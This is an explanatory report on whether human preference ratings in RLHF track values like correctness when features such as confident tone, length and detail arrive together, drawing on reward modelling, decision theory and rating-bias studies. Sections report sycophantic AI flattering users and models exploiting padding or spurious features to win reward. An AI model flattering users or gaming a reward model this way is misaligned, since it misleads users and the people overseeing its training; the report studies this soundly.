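# Do human preference ratings track the values they are meant to express when features of an outcome cannot be separated?

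## What a preference rating records and what it is meant to express

A preference rating is a judgement of which of two outcomes is better, or a score for a single outcome. Developers of language models collect many such ratings because they want answers to have qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and tact, that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that ratings are practical because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a rater judges each answer as a bundle, meaning an outcome whose features all come together, and may care about only some of those features.

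For example, a patient might ask a chatbot what dose of a drug to take. Answer A gives the correct dose but adds that the amount depends on body weight and that a pharmacist should confirm it. Answer B confidently gives a wrong dose in one sentence. A rater with no medical training reads both and chooses B with a single click. Correctness is the wanted quality, which is the feature the developer wants the rating to reward. The confident tone is an accompaniment, which is a feature that comes along with others and deserves no reward of its own.

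Lay raters miss errors of this sort. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed lay participants medical answers from doctors and from a language model, after physicians had graded the model's answers for accuracy. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and reported a strong tendency to follow them. They scored one answer at a time, and the experimenters did not vary the tone, so the study leaves open whether confidence misled them.

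The click on B is compatible with several states of mind:

- The rater believes that B's dose is right, having taken the confident tone for a sign of knowledge.
- The rater cannot tell which dose is right and picks the answer that reads better.
- The rater suspects that A is right but understands "helpful" to mean direct, and A sends the patient off to a pharmacist.
- The rater put a preference together on the spot, from whatever stood out, and would have clicked on A if A had come first.
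- The rater has no preference and clicks because the task will not continue without a click.

A click on A would be only slightly easier to interpret. The rater may have recognised that the dose was correct, or may like caution and have liked it just as much if the dose had been wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort ratings along similar lines into non-attitudes (no preference behind the answer), constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. Their main test is consistency, since a genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded. When they dropped the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those flips may come from close votes, where removing any rater can easily change the result.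 Consistency tests also cannot detect a rater who reads "helpful" as "direct", because that rater consistently expresses a genuine preference for directness, which is not what the developer asked about.

Developers have also not always settled what they want a rating to express. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on the ratings of about 40 contractors. The contractors had to infer from each prompt what its writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could infer wrongly. The contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when rating training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those were what the developers really cared about. Contractors might well prefer an answer that confidently states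 a wrong dose under the first instruction but reject it under the second.

### From clicks to a trained model

The standard method for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already applied its main parts to language models. People picked the best of four texts, their picks trained a second model to score texts, and the language model was then trained to produce texts that scored well. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so ranking nine responses produced 36 pairs.

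To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of A, a hidden number representing how good the rater finds it. If two options have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time. We can also use the formula to estimate differences in reward from clicks. If 70 raters in 100 click on B, then r(B) − r(A) = ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

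A reward model is a model trained on preference ratings to give any response such a number. In practice it is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one score instead of a next word. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the rated pairs. This loss is large when the loser outscores the winner, so training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 2 for answer A is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

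Developers then train the policy, the model that produces the responses, to earn high rewards without straying too far from where it began. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the starting model. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty has a purpose beyond caution, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales.

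In the drug question, a small β, meaning a light penalty, turns the raters' moderate majority for B into near certainty. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the best policy splits them 30 to 70, as the raters did. With β = 0.1, it writes B nearly 4,800 times for every A.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the best policy the other way round, for the reward:

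r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore use the log-ratio as an implicit reward in the loss above and train the policy on the rated pairs without reinforcement learning. DPO makes training much simpler, but it relies on the same clicks and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it does not recover any reasons the clicks didn't record.

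### One number for many reasons

Every step of this recipe loses some of the rater's reasons. The rater may have weighed dose, tone and clarity, but the interface records only a click. Some interfaces record a graded choice. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each rating to a win or a loss for the reward model. A win is only relative, so one answer wins even if both give the wrong dose. The reward model then fits a single number to each answer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert lists what that number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the rater's culture and the interface.

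Suppose that correctness and confidence each add a fixed amount to the reward, though the worth of one feature can depend on another. A is only correct and B is only confident, so the gap of 0.85 fixes only the difference between the two amounts. Raters who give correctness 0 and confidence 0.85 produce that gap, and so do raters who give correctness 2 and confidence 2.85. The two groups would differ on a third answer, C, that is both correct and confident. Against B, C would get half the votes in the first group and 88% in the second. Without comparisons like C against B, the ratings cannot show which group produced them. If two features always occur together, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, their effects cannot be separated at all.

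Single scores are still informative. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people score the overall quality of model outputs and another group mark ten types of error in the same outputs. Six of the ten types lowered the overall score, and most of the rest were too rare to judge. Refusals to answer lowered the score most and factual errors much less, so the overall score mostly reflects things other than correctness.

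### Two places where values can be lost

Between what a rater cares about and what a reward model rewards there are two gaps, and they need different repairs.

The rater's divergence is the difference between what a rating favours and what the rater values, in the everyday sense of caring about something. (Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that the word can cause confusion, because reinforcement learning also uses "value" for an estimate of future reward.) The rater in the example wants patients to get the right dose but clicks on the wrong one, and this divergence arises entirely before any training starts.

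The model's divergence is the difference between what a trained reward model favours and what the ratings favour. If a panel of pharmacists always chose the correct dose, but the correct answers in their pairs were mostly also the confident ones, a reward model trained on their ratings might learn to score answers by their confidence. It could then rank B above A, although every pharmacist would choose A.

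A reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would still reproduce any divergence between the ratings and the values they are meant to express. Accuracy on held-out ratings therefore measures only the model's divergence from the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on groups of them predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy, nearly as well as another contractor would. But if a confident tone sways most raters in the same direction, they will agree with each other, and with the reward model, in preferring an answer that gives the wrong dose.

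Researchers often study either the gap between people's values and their ratings or the gap between those ratings and the trained model, and assume the other gap away. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add a suspect feature such as jargon or vagueness and asked people to choose between the versions. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Because the study measures error against the human majority, it does not count jargon's influence on the voters as an error. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) similarly assume in their theory that preferences depend only on the features that matter. They ask how a policy can come to rely on spurious features, which predict the ratings without changing the true worth of a response. Under that assumption, raters make no systematic mistakes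 about tone or length, so all the errors arise in training. In the real drug-dose case, the rater's judgment and the training may well both go wrong.

### How features come to arrive together

Neither gap would matter much if correctness and confidence varied freely across answers. They often do not, and it makes a practical difference why.

Sometimes a feature matches correctness only because the sample is small. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with correctness, and the correct answer is equally likely to have more or less of it. In five pairs, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the correct answer has more of it every time. Text has many features, and out of a thousand irrelevant ones, about 31 would match correctness in all five pairs by luck. With twenty pairs from the same source, only about one irrelevant feature in a million would still match.

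Collecting more pairs does not help when the models that write the answers tend to produce two features together. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the drug-dose pair, with its hedged truth and confident error, is an exception to the general tendency. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A rater who rewarded only confidence would therefore often reward correctness by accident, and an expert who rewarded only correctness would produce ratings that favour confidence. Hedging is still a poor guide to whether a single answer is wrong, since 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The features that accompany a valued one can also occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* names sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and expressed confidence as the features most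 likely to be coupled with length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of work-related questions, which draw formal answers, so raters hardly ever see informal answers to them.

Because these ties come from the writers' habits, a developer can try to loosen them by changing the instructions. This is difficult, since an instruction meant to change one feature can change others. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write in a cautious and uncertain way, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. Raters also found answers in simple language less assertive.

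Other features are inseparable by nature. A complete answer needs some length, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers both complete and succinct are rare. An editor can cut padding from a long answer about a dose, but at some point the next cut removes a warning that the patient needs. Beyond that point, neither the rater nor anyone producing answers can vary completeness and length separately, and no larger dataset or better-instructed model will supply an answer that is shorter and still complete. The hedge in answer A may be another example. If the right dose depends on body weight, an answer that omits this condition is not quite correct, so the hedge is partly what makes the answer correct rather than a separate feature.

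## Whether the worth of an outcome can be divided among its features

The complaint that a rating gives confidence too much credit assumes that confidence deserves some definite amount. The sums for answers A, B and C made the same assumption when they gave correctness and confidence a fixed number of points each. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with many features, write the assumption as an additive value function:

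v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an outcome with n features, xᵢ is the level of feature i, and vᵢ turns that level into points. If the formula holds, "the value of one feature" means the change in the total when that feature changes, and that change is the same whatever levels the other features have.

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that an additive function can represent a person's preferences over three or more features only if the features are mutually preferentially independent. They credit this condition to Gérard Debreu and to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Features meet it if, for any group of them, the person ranks the possible combinations the same way whatever levels the other features are fixed at. For example, a reader who would accept a colder tone in exchange for more detail in a correct answer must accept the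 same exchange in a wrong one. With only two features, an additive function requires a further condition on trade-offs.

### A feature that helps and harms

Suppose a reader gives these values to four possible answers to a factual question:

| | Detailed | Terse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

The wrong, detailed answer is the worst because the detail makes the error more convincing. Detail adds 2 to a correct answer and takes 2 from a wrong one, so it has no single weight. Rescaling the numbers does not fix this, because "detailed" would still have to earn more points than "terse" in the top row and fewer in the bottom row. Correctness always helps, but it adds 7 to a detailed answer and only 3 to a terse one.

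We can still calculate the average effect of detail. If a share p of the answers is correct and a writer adds detail to answers at random, their value changes by 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average. This average is +1.2 when 80% of the answers are correct and −1.2 when 20% are, although the reader's values are the same in both cases. A weight for detail estimated from a dataset therefore depends partly on how often the answers in that dataset were correct.

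Additivity can also fail in a milder way that leaves the order of outcomes intact. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these do not depend on the third, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive function ranks lives correctly. But the same improvement in quality is worth more to this person in a longer life. This violates what decision analysts call difference independence, which requires a change in one feature to add the same value at every level of the others.

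This matters when someone scores the features one at a time. If an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally say 0.6, but the halfway point in the correct additive function is about 0.45. Adding up the natural answers can reverse a ranking. With equal weights, and each score running from 0 to 1, the sum ranks one year in perfect health above 25 years at half health, even though the 25 years are two and a half times as good by the person's own formula.

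A reward model with fixed feature weights also needs this stronger condition. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two outcomes' rewards determines how often raters are predicted to choose one over the other, so taking logarithms of the rewards to make the features add up would change the predicted choice rates.

### Moore's wholes and Kagan's fallacy

Philosophers reached the same problem by asking what a part is worth on its own. In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) proposed an isolation test for intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, in which we imagine the thing existing alone and ask whether its existence would be good. The test led him to his principle of organic unities, which holds that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Moore thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness alone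 also has little, but that awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal.

This test is hard to run on detail. A detailed answer to a factual question is always either correct or wrong, so we can't imagine detail on its own. We could say that detail in itself is worth 0 and that the combinations add or subtract 2, but no observation would distinguish this from other ways of dividing the same four totals.

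Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, made a related criticism of a common form of moral argument. Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates this form of argument with James Rachels's example of two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One man drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. Kagan objects that this follows only if the difference contributes the same amount in every setting.

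The objection applies directly to experiments on ratings, because an edited pair (two versions of one response meant to differ in a single feature) is a contrast of this kind. A researcher who edited only wrong answers from the table would conclude that detail does harm, while one who edited only correct answers would conclude that it helps, and each would be right about the answers they edited.

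Brown replies to Moore and Kagan that a sum can always match the values of the wholes if we choose the parts suitably. For the table, his parts would be statements about what an answer is not. His formula assigns 4 to "not both wrong and detailed", 2 to "not both wrong and terse", −1 to "not both correct and terse", and −3 to "not both correct and detailed". Only the first three are true of a correct, detailed answer, and they add up to 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, its value in the table. The sums for the other three answers also match the table.

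So additivity in Brown's sense rules nothing out, but none of his four numbers is the value of detail. This would not trouble Brown, who thinks that in practice only the values of things that can exist on their own matter. A quarter of a painting can hang on a wall by itself. Detail cannot exist on its own, just as redness cannot exist without being scarlet, crimson or some other shade. Brown writes about intrinsic value, and people want an answer about a drug dose mostly for its effects, but the arithmetic is the same.

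Graham Oddie, whose proposal Brown discusses, picks more natural parts. On a view he takes from Kant, happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. The table has the same pattern. Oddie restores additivity by replacing "happy" with "gets what they deserve". We can likewise replace "detailed" with "as detailed as it should be", which is true of the correct, detailed answer and the wrong, terse one. If we start from −2 for the wrong, detailed answer, adding 5 for correctness and 2 for fitting detail gives all four values exactly.

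A rater must know whether an answer is correct to tell whether the detail fits, so the new feature does not help a rater who cannot judge correctness. The repair is also not always possible. If answers are equally worthless unless they are both correct and intelligible, no two features of Oddie's kind will add up to the right totals.

In *Is value additive?*, Wolfgang Schwarz holds that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, and he begins from things a person desires for their own sake, such as freedom from pain. Detail would probably not appear in such a sum. A reader wants to understand the truth and avoid being misled, and detail helps with the first when an answer is correct and hinders the second when it is wrong. This may be the right account of the reader's ultimate aims, but a rater judges answers, and whether detail makes an answer better or worse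 still depends on whether the answer is correct.

### Why adding often works anyway

A sum of feature scores can predict well even when the features do not contribute additively. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes predicted how highly a psychology faculty would later rate its graduate students, using their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. He put the three on a common scale and added them, and the sum correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19, though Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the 111 students.

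Dawes reports a laboratory study that is closer to the present problem. The experimenters assigned each ellipse a value using the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, so no feature has a fixed weight. The plain sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the true values, while the judgments of people who had learned the task with feedback after every trial correlated 0.84.

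Dawes explains that such sums work well even with wrong weights, as long as the signs are right. He requires each feature to be conditionally monotone, meaning that more of it predicts a better outcome whatever the levels of the other features. In the table, correctness meets this requirement but detail does not. If we weight the two equally, the correct, terse answer (worth 3) ties with the wrong, detailed one (worth −2). The best additive formula for the four answers, if all are equally common, gives 5 points to correctness and none to detail. This formula cannot distinguish helpful detail from harmful detail, even though its correlation with the true values is 0.93.

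Dawes also gives a reason to collect judgements of separate features where people can make them. He thinks experts are good at noticing what matters but poor at combining it. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical combination of their coded features did.

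His other case is a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Each side argued for a particular bullet, as though stopping power and injury had to rise together. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those effects. The risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, but stopping power varied separately from both. Weighting the three effects equally, Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. Because the two risks could not be separated, the equal weights probably counted much the same harm twice, but the chosen bullet was still better on every effect.

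### A preference compares whole outcomes

A rater whose choice reflects tone and length as well as correctness may be doing exactly what the word "preference" implies. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) argues that preferences, as economists use the term, are rankings of alternatives by everything the person considers relevant to the choice. He calls such rankings total, as opposed to partial. Jill's ranking of options by how much she would enjoy them is partial, as is her ranking by how much they would benefit her uncle. Her preference takes in both, along with anything else she cares about. It need not be wise or well informed, and Hausman allows that parts of it may rest on whim.

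A total preference does not attach to a single feature either. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten and whether the ice cream will drip on his suit, so Hausman says that, strictly speaking, Jack ranks complete states of the world. By the same reasoning, the reader in the table prefers some detailed answers to some terse ones, rather than detail itself to terseness.

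Erik Angner objects, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), that preferences in economics are not judgements of this kind and need no explicit definition. Part of his worry, as Hausman reports it, is that people would have to weigh a huge number of partial evaluations to form total ones. Hausman replies that he never claimed they do. He says that a complete and consistent ranking is an idealisation, and that calling a preference total implies nothing about how the person came to have it. Whichever of them is right, Hausman's distinction between total and partial evaluations matters for interpreting ratings, because "Which answer is better?" calls for a different judgement from "Which answer is more accurate?", and a response to one may be a poor response to the other.

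A rating of a whole outcome is not wrong merely because it reflects every feature. If a rater cares about warmth for its own sake, a rating that rewards warmth matches the rater's values. The developer may have wanted to know only whether the answer was correct, but then the developer either asked the wrong question or misread an overall rating as a judgment of correctness. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered overall scores more than factual errors did, and even this could accurately reflect what their raters cared about.

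Choices can still misrepresent preferences. In an example Hausman borrows from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent go to the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers another that he wrongly believes is closed. Like Tony, a rater who wants the correct dose may pick the wrong one, believing it is correct. That rating reflects a false belief as well as a preference. Ratings can also misrepresent preferences when tone sways a rater who does not care about tone.

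### When a rating tracks a value

In the rest of this report, a rating tracks a value if it moves in the right direction when the wanted quality changes and everything else stays fixed. For correctness, the test is to compare a correct and an incorrect version of an answer that are otherwise the same. The correct version should score higher, or raters should choose it more often, whether both versions are detailed or terse. This standard avoids requiring fixed weights, which may not exist, and avoids treating every influence of another feature as an error.

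Ratings that matched the table would track correctness, even though its worth varies between 3 and 7. Neither more detail nor less is always better, so for detail we have to apply the standard to correct and wrong answers separately.

The standard does not specify how much each feature should count. Suppose raters gave the correct, detailed answer 10, the wrong, detailed one 9, the correct, terse one 1 and the wrong, terse one 0. These scores track correctness, because each correct answer scores higher than the wrong answer with the same level of detail, but they also put the wrong, detailed answer far above the correct, terse one. In the drug example, the rater's choice of B does not show that the rater fails to track correctness, because A and B differ in tone as well as dose. To find out, we would need to show the rater the right and wrong doses in the same tone.

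Often such a comparison is missing only because nobody has written the other answer. In these cases the standard still has a clear meaning, but the existing ratings are not enough to determine whether they meet it.

Completeness and length are a harder case, because nobody can vary them separately in an answer without padding, so the comparison the standard calls for is impossible. Developers can still ask whether the ratings rank unpadded answers correctly as wholes. If they do, it does not matter among those answers whether the credit goes to completeness or to the length that comes with it. Anyone can also increase length alone by padding an answer. If padding raises the rating, the rating is rewarding length, and a model that writes answers can add any amount of padding.

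The hedge in answer A needs different treatment because the condition about body weight may be part of what makes the answer correct. If so, it makes sense to count the condition as part of the wanted quality. The rest of the hedge is how hesitantly the answer states the condition, which a writer can vary without changing the dose or the condition.

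## How raters judge outcomes whose features arrive together

Raters who choose answer B, which gives the wrong dose, may have misperceived the dose as correct because of the confident tone. They may instead have substituted an easier judgement, about which answer sounds more knowledgeable. Or they may have made a trade-off, knowingly giving up accuracy for directness. That would be odd with a drug dose, but people do make such trade-offs when less is at stake, as when a reader knowingly prefers a lively history of Rome with a few wrong dates to a dull one with none.

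When a rater makes trade-offs, correctness still affects the rating. Given two equally lively histories, the rater would prefer the one with the right dates. With misperception or substitution, however, an answer that sounds right may earn the same rating whether its facts are right or wrong.

One way to detect a trade-off is to tell raters which dose is correct. Raters who made a trade-off should keep their choice, while those who misperceived or substituted should change it. Another way is to ask only about accuracy, because a rater who merely likes a confident tone has no reason to report fewer errors in a confident answer.

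### Misperception and the halo effect

In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike examined ratings in which army officers scored men separately for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Men who scored high on one quality tended to score high on the others. For three of the raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities. He concluded that a general impression of each man influenced every separate score, which psychologists now call the halo effect. But he had no independent measure of leadership or character, so he could not show how much of the correlation was real.

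Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in *The Halo Effect* (1977) by keeping the person the same. They showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent, and who acted warmly in one film and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm film found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold film found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these judgements. Those who saw the cold film even believed that his looks and accent had made them dislike him. Asking raters to explain their choices may therefore not reveal a halo effect.

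These students made no factual mistake, because whether an accent is pleasant has no correct answer. Language models allow a stricter test because we can check their statements. Hosking and colleagues replaced some of a model's answers with ones it had written for other prompts. The replacements were irrelevant, but they should have contained no more false statements than usual, and the researchers told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters rightly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

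Their main experiment varied tone. The researchers used hidden instructions to tell five models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. Another pair of instructions asked for simple or technical language. Crowdworkers (paid online raters) marked the errors in 1,500 outputs. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves.

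| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the answers became more assertive in tone, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at about one eleventh of it in assertive ones. The pattern was the same for answers that misrepresented the request. The crowdworkers reported this in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers reported it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

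The researchers' estimates of the error rates are rough. They had 300 outputs across five settings, or about 60 per setting, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight errors. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the finding requires only that assertive answers did not contain far fewer errors than cautious ones, and the researchers' counts contain no evidence that they did.

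The form asked crowdworkers whether an answer contained a factual error and told them to look facts up, so a preference for assertive answers would not explain these results. Such a preference better explains the overall quality scores, which a separate group gave using whatever criteria they thought important. Those scores correlated 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. That correlation is hard to interpret, though, because the assertiveness question also asked how persuasive the answer was, and persuasive answers are often good ones.

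*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a test in which liking should matter even less. In a puzzle game, a Helper tells a Worker where to place each piece. The 210 participants read an exchange, including the Worker's latest message, and accepted or rejected the move. When the messages were generic, they accepted 79.0% of correct moves and 78.3% of wrong ones, although the Worker placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in these games. When the messages were hedged, participants accepted 73.7% of correct moves and 36.4% of wrong ones. Others who could see the board distinguished correct moves from wrong ones about as well, accepting 64.8% of correct moves and 30.1% of wrong ones.

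The generic messages gave participants no way to tell right moves from wrong ones, though they did not necessarily mislead anyone. People seem to accept a move when they see no reason to reject it. Hedges helped less when they were placed using a measure of the Worker's uncertainty. Participants then accepted 60.1% of correct moves and 50.2% of wrong ones. They responded to the hedges, but the hedges often appeared in the wrong places.

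The same is true of ordinary answers from language models. In *Wrong with Confidence*, a randomly chosen right answer is more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

### Substitution and the easier question

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick gave the standard account of substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). When people have to judge one attribute of a thing, they often judge another that comes to mind more easily and give that as their answer. The paper's main example is a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which participants read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy and rather mechanical graduate student. One group ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each, and another ranked them by how much he resembled a typical student in each. The two rankings correlated 0.97. A third group estimated how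 many students each field had. The likelihood ranking correlated −0.65 with those estimates, although a large field is a better guess than a small one, other things equal. The participants who ranked likelihood seem to have judged resemblance instead.

In the drug example, a rater who substitutes may know something useful but not think of it when answering the question. A reminder could help that rater, but not one who is mistaken about the dose.

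Hosking and colleagues have some evidence that reminders help raters take errors into account. Some raters gave an overall score after going through a list of error types, while others gave one without seeing the list. In almost every case, the overall scores of those who had seen the list correlated more strongly with the errors. The list evidently helped them notice errors that would otherwise have counted for less. They may also have inferred from the list what the researchers wanted, while the other raters didn't care much about such errors.

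Christopher Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) provides a cleaner case because it told participants the relevant features, so they didn't have to notice them. It asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

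Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while someone who sees both can compare the numbers of entries. Misperception can't explain the reversal, since the description stated the number of entries. A plain dislike of torn covers can't explain it either, because buyers who cared more about the cover than about 10,000 extra entries would have paid less for the torn dictionary in both settings.

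Showing raters two answers side by side, the usual way of collecting preference ratings, helps them judge only features whose differences are visible. If answers A and B give different doses, a rater can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Differences in length, format and tone also become easier to see. Side-by-side rating therefore probably helps raters judge completeness, but may do nothing for correctness beyond warning them that there is something to check. Users usually read one answer at a time, so a difference that decides a comparison might never have mattered to them.

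*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) reports that participants agreed about equally with a human's and an AI's annotations of ableist language when judging them sentence by sentence. Overall, however, 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations, 23.4% preferred the human's and 32.7% had no preference. The paper attributes the preference for the AI to its style and structure. This might be substitution, but simply liking clear formatting explains it at least as well, since it is sensible to choose the more readable of two equally accurate sets of annotations. Some participants may also have preferred the AI's work for its substance, because its corrections rated higher in six of the seven surveys.

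Training raters and giving them incentives, as Hosking and colleagues suggest, might reduce substitution by making careful judgement worth the effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people checked labels suggested by an AI, extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Annotators with more negative attitudes to AI corrected its suggestions more often, including suggestions that were already right. Disliking AI is no reason to call a correct label wrong, so this looks like a halo effect from the label's source rather than a trade-off. However, more than half of the annotators did not fill in the attitude survey, and the offer of extra pay may have meant little to those who did not expect to earn it.

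### Flattery as a possible trade-off

Liking is a more plausible explanation when the accompanying feature is agreement, because people enjoy hearing that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that other users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended them or agreed with that verdict. The defending replies came from a version of GPT-4o that predated the update users criticised as too flattering. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

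In both experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality. The replies also led participants to see themselves as more in the right in the conflict, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and made them less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 10% respectively.

Participants called the affirming chatbot and the other chatbot "objective" or "fair" about equally often. If they had knowingly traded honest advice for comfort, we might expect them to have described the affirming one as supportive but biased. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people, in which flattery had a larger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. A warm, human-like style did not change how much participants thought they were in the right. These results suggest that many participants mistook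 agreement for an impartial verdict.

The evidence is weaker for people's own conflicts. Nobody had independently judged who was in the wrong, and the less agreeable chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some users had presumably behaved well, so the affirming chatbot was more accurate for them and they were right to rate it higher. The Reddit cases avoid this problem if we accept the Reddit verdicts as correct.

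*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between three AIs with identical instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. One was sycophantic, one challenged the user, and a neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. After trying all three, 54.6% of 500 participants chose the sycophantic AI, for feeling understood rather than for useful advice. They seem to have known what they were getting, so their choice looks like a trade-off. They may still have misjudged the downside. As the title indicates, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time, which nobody could learn from a short trial.

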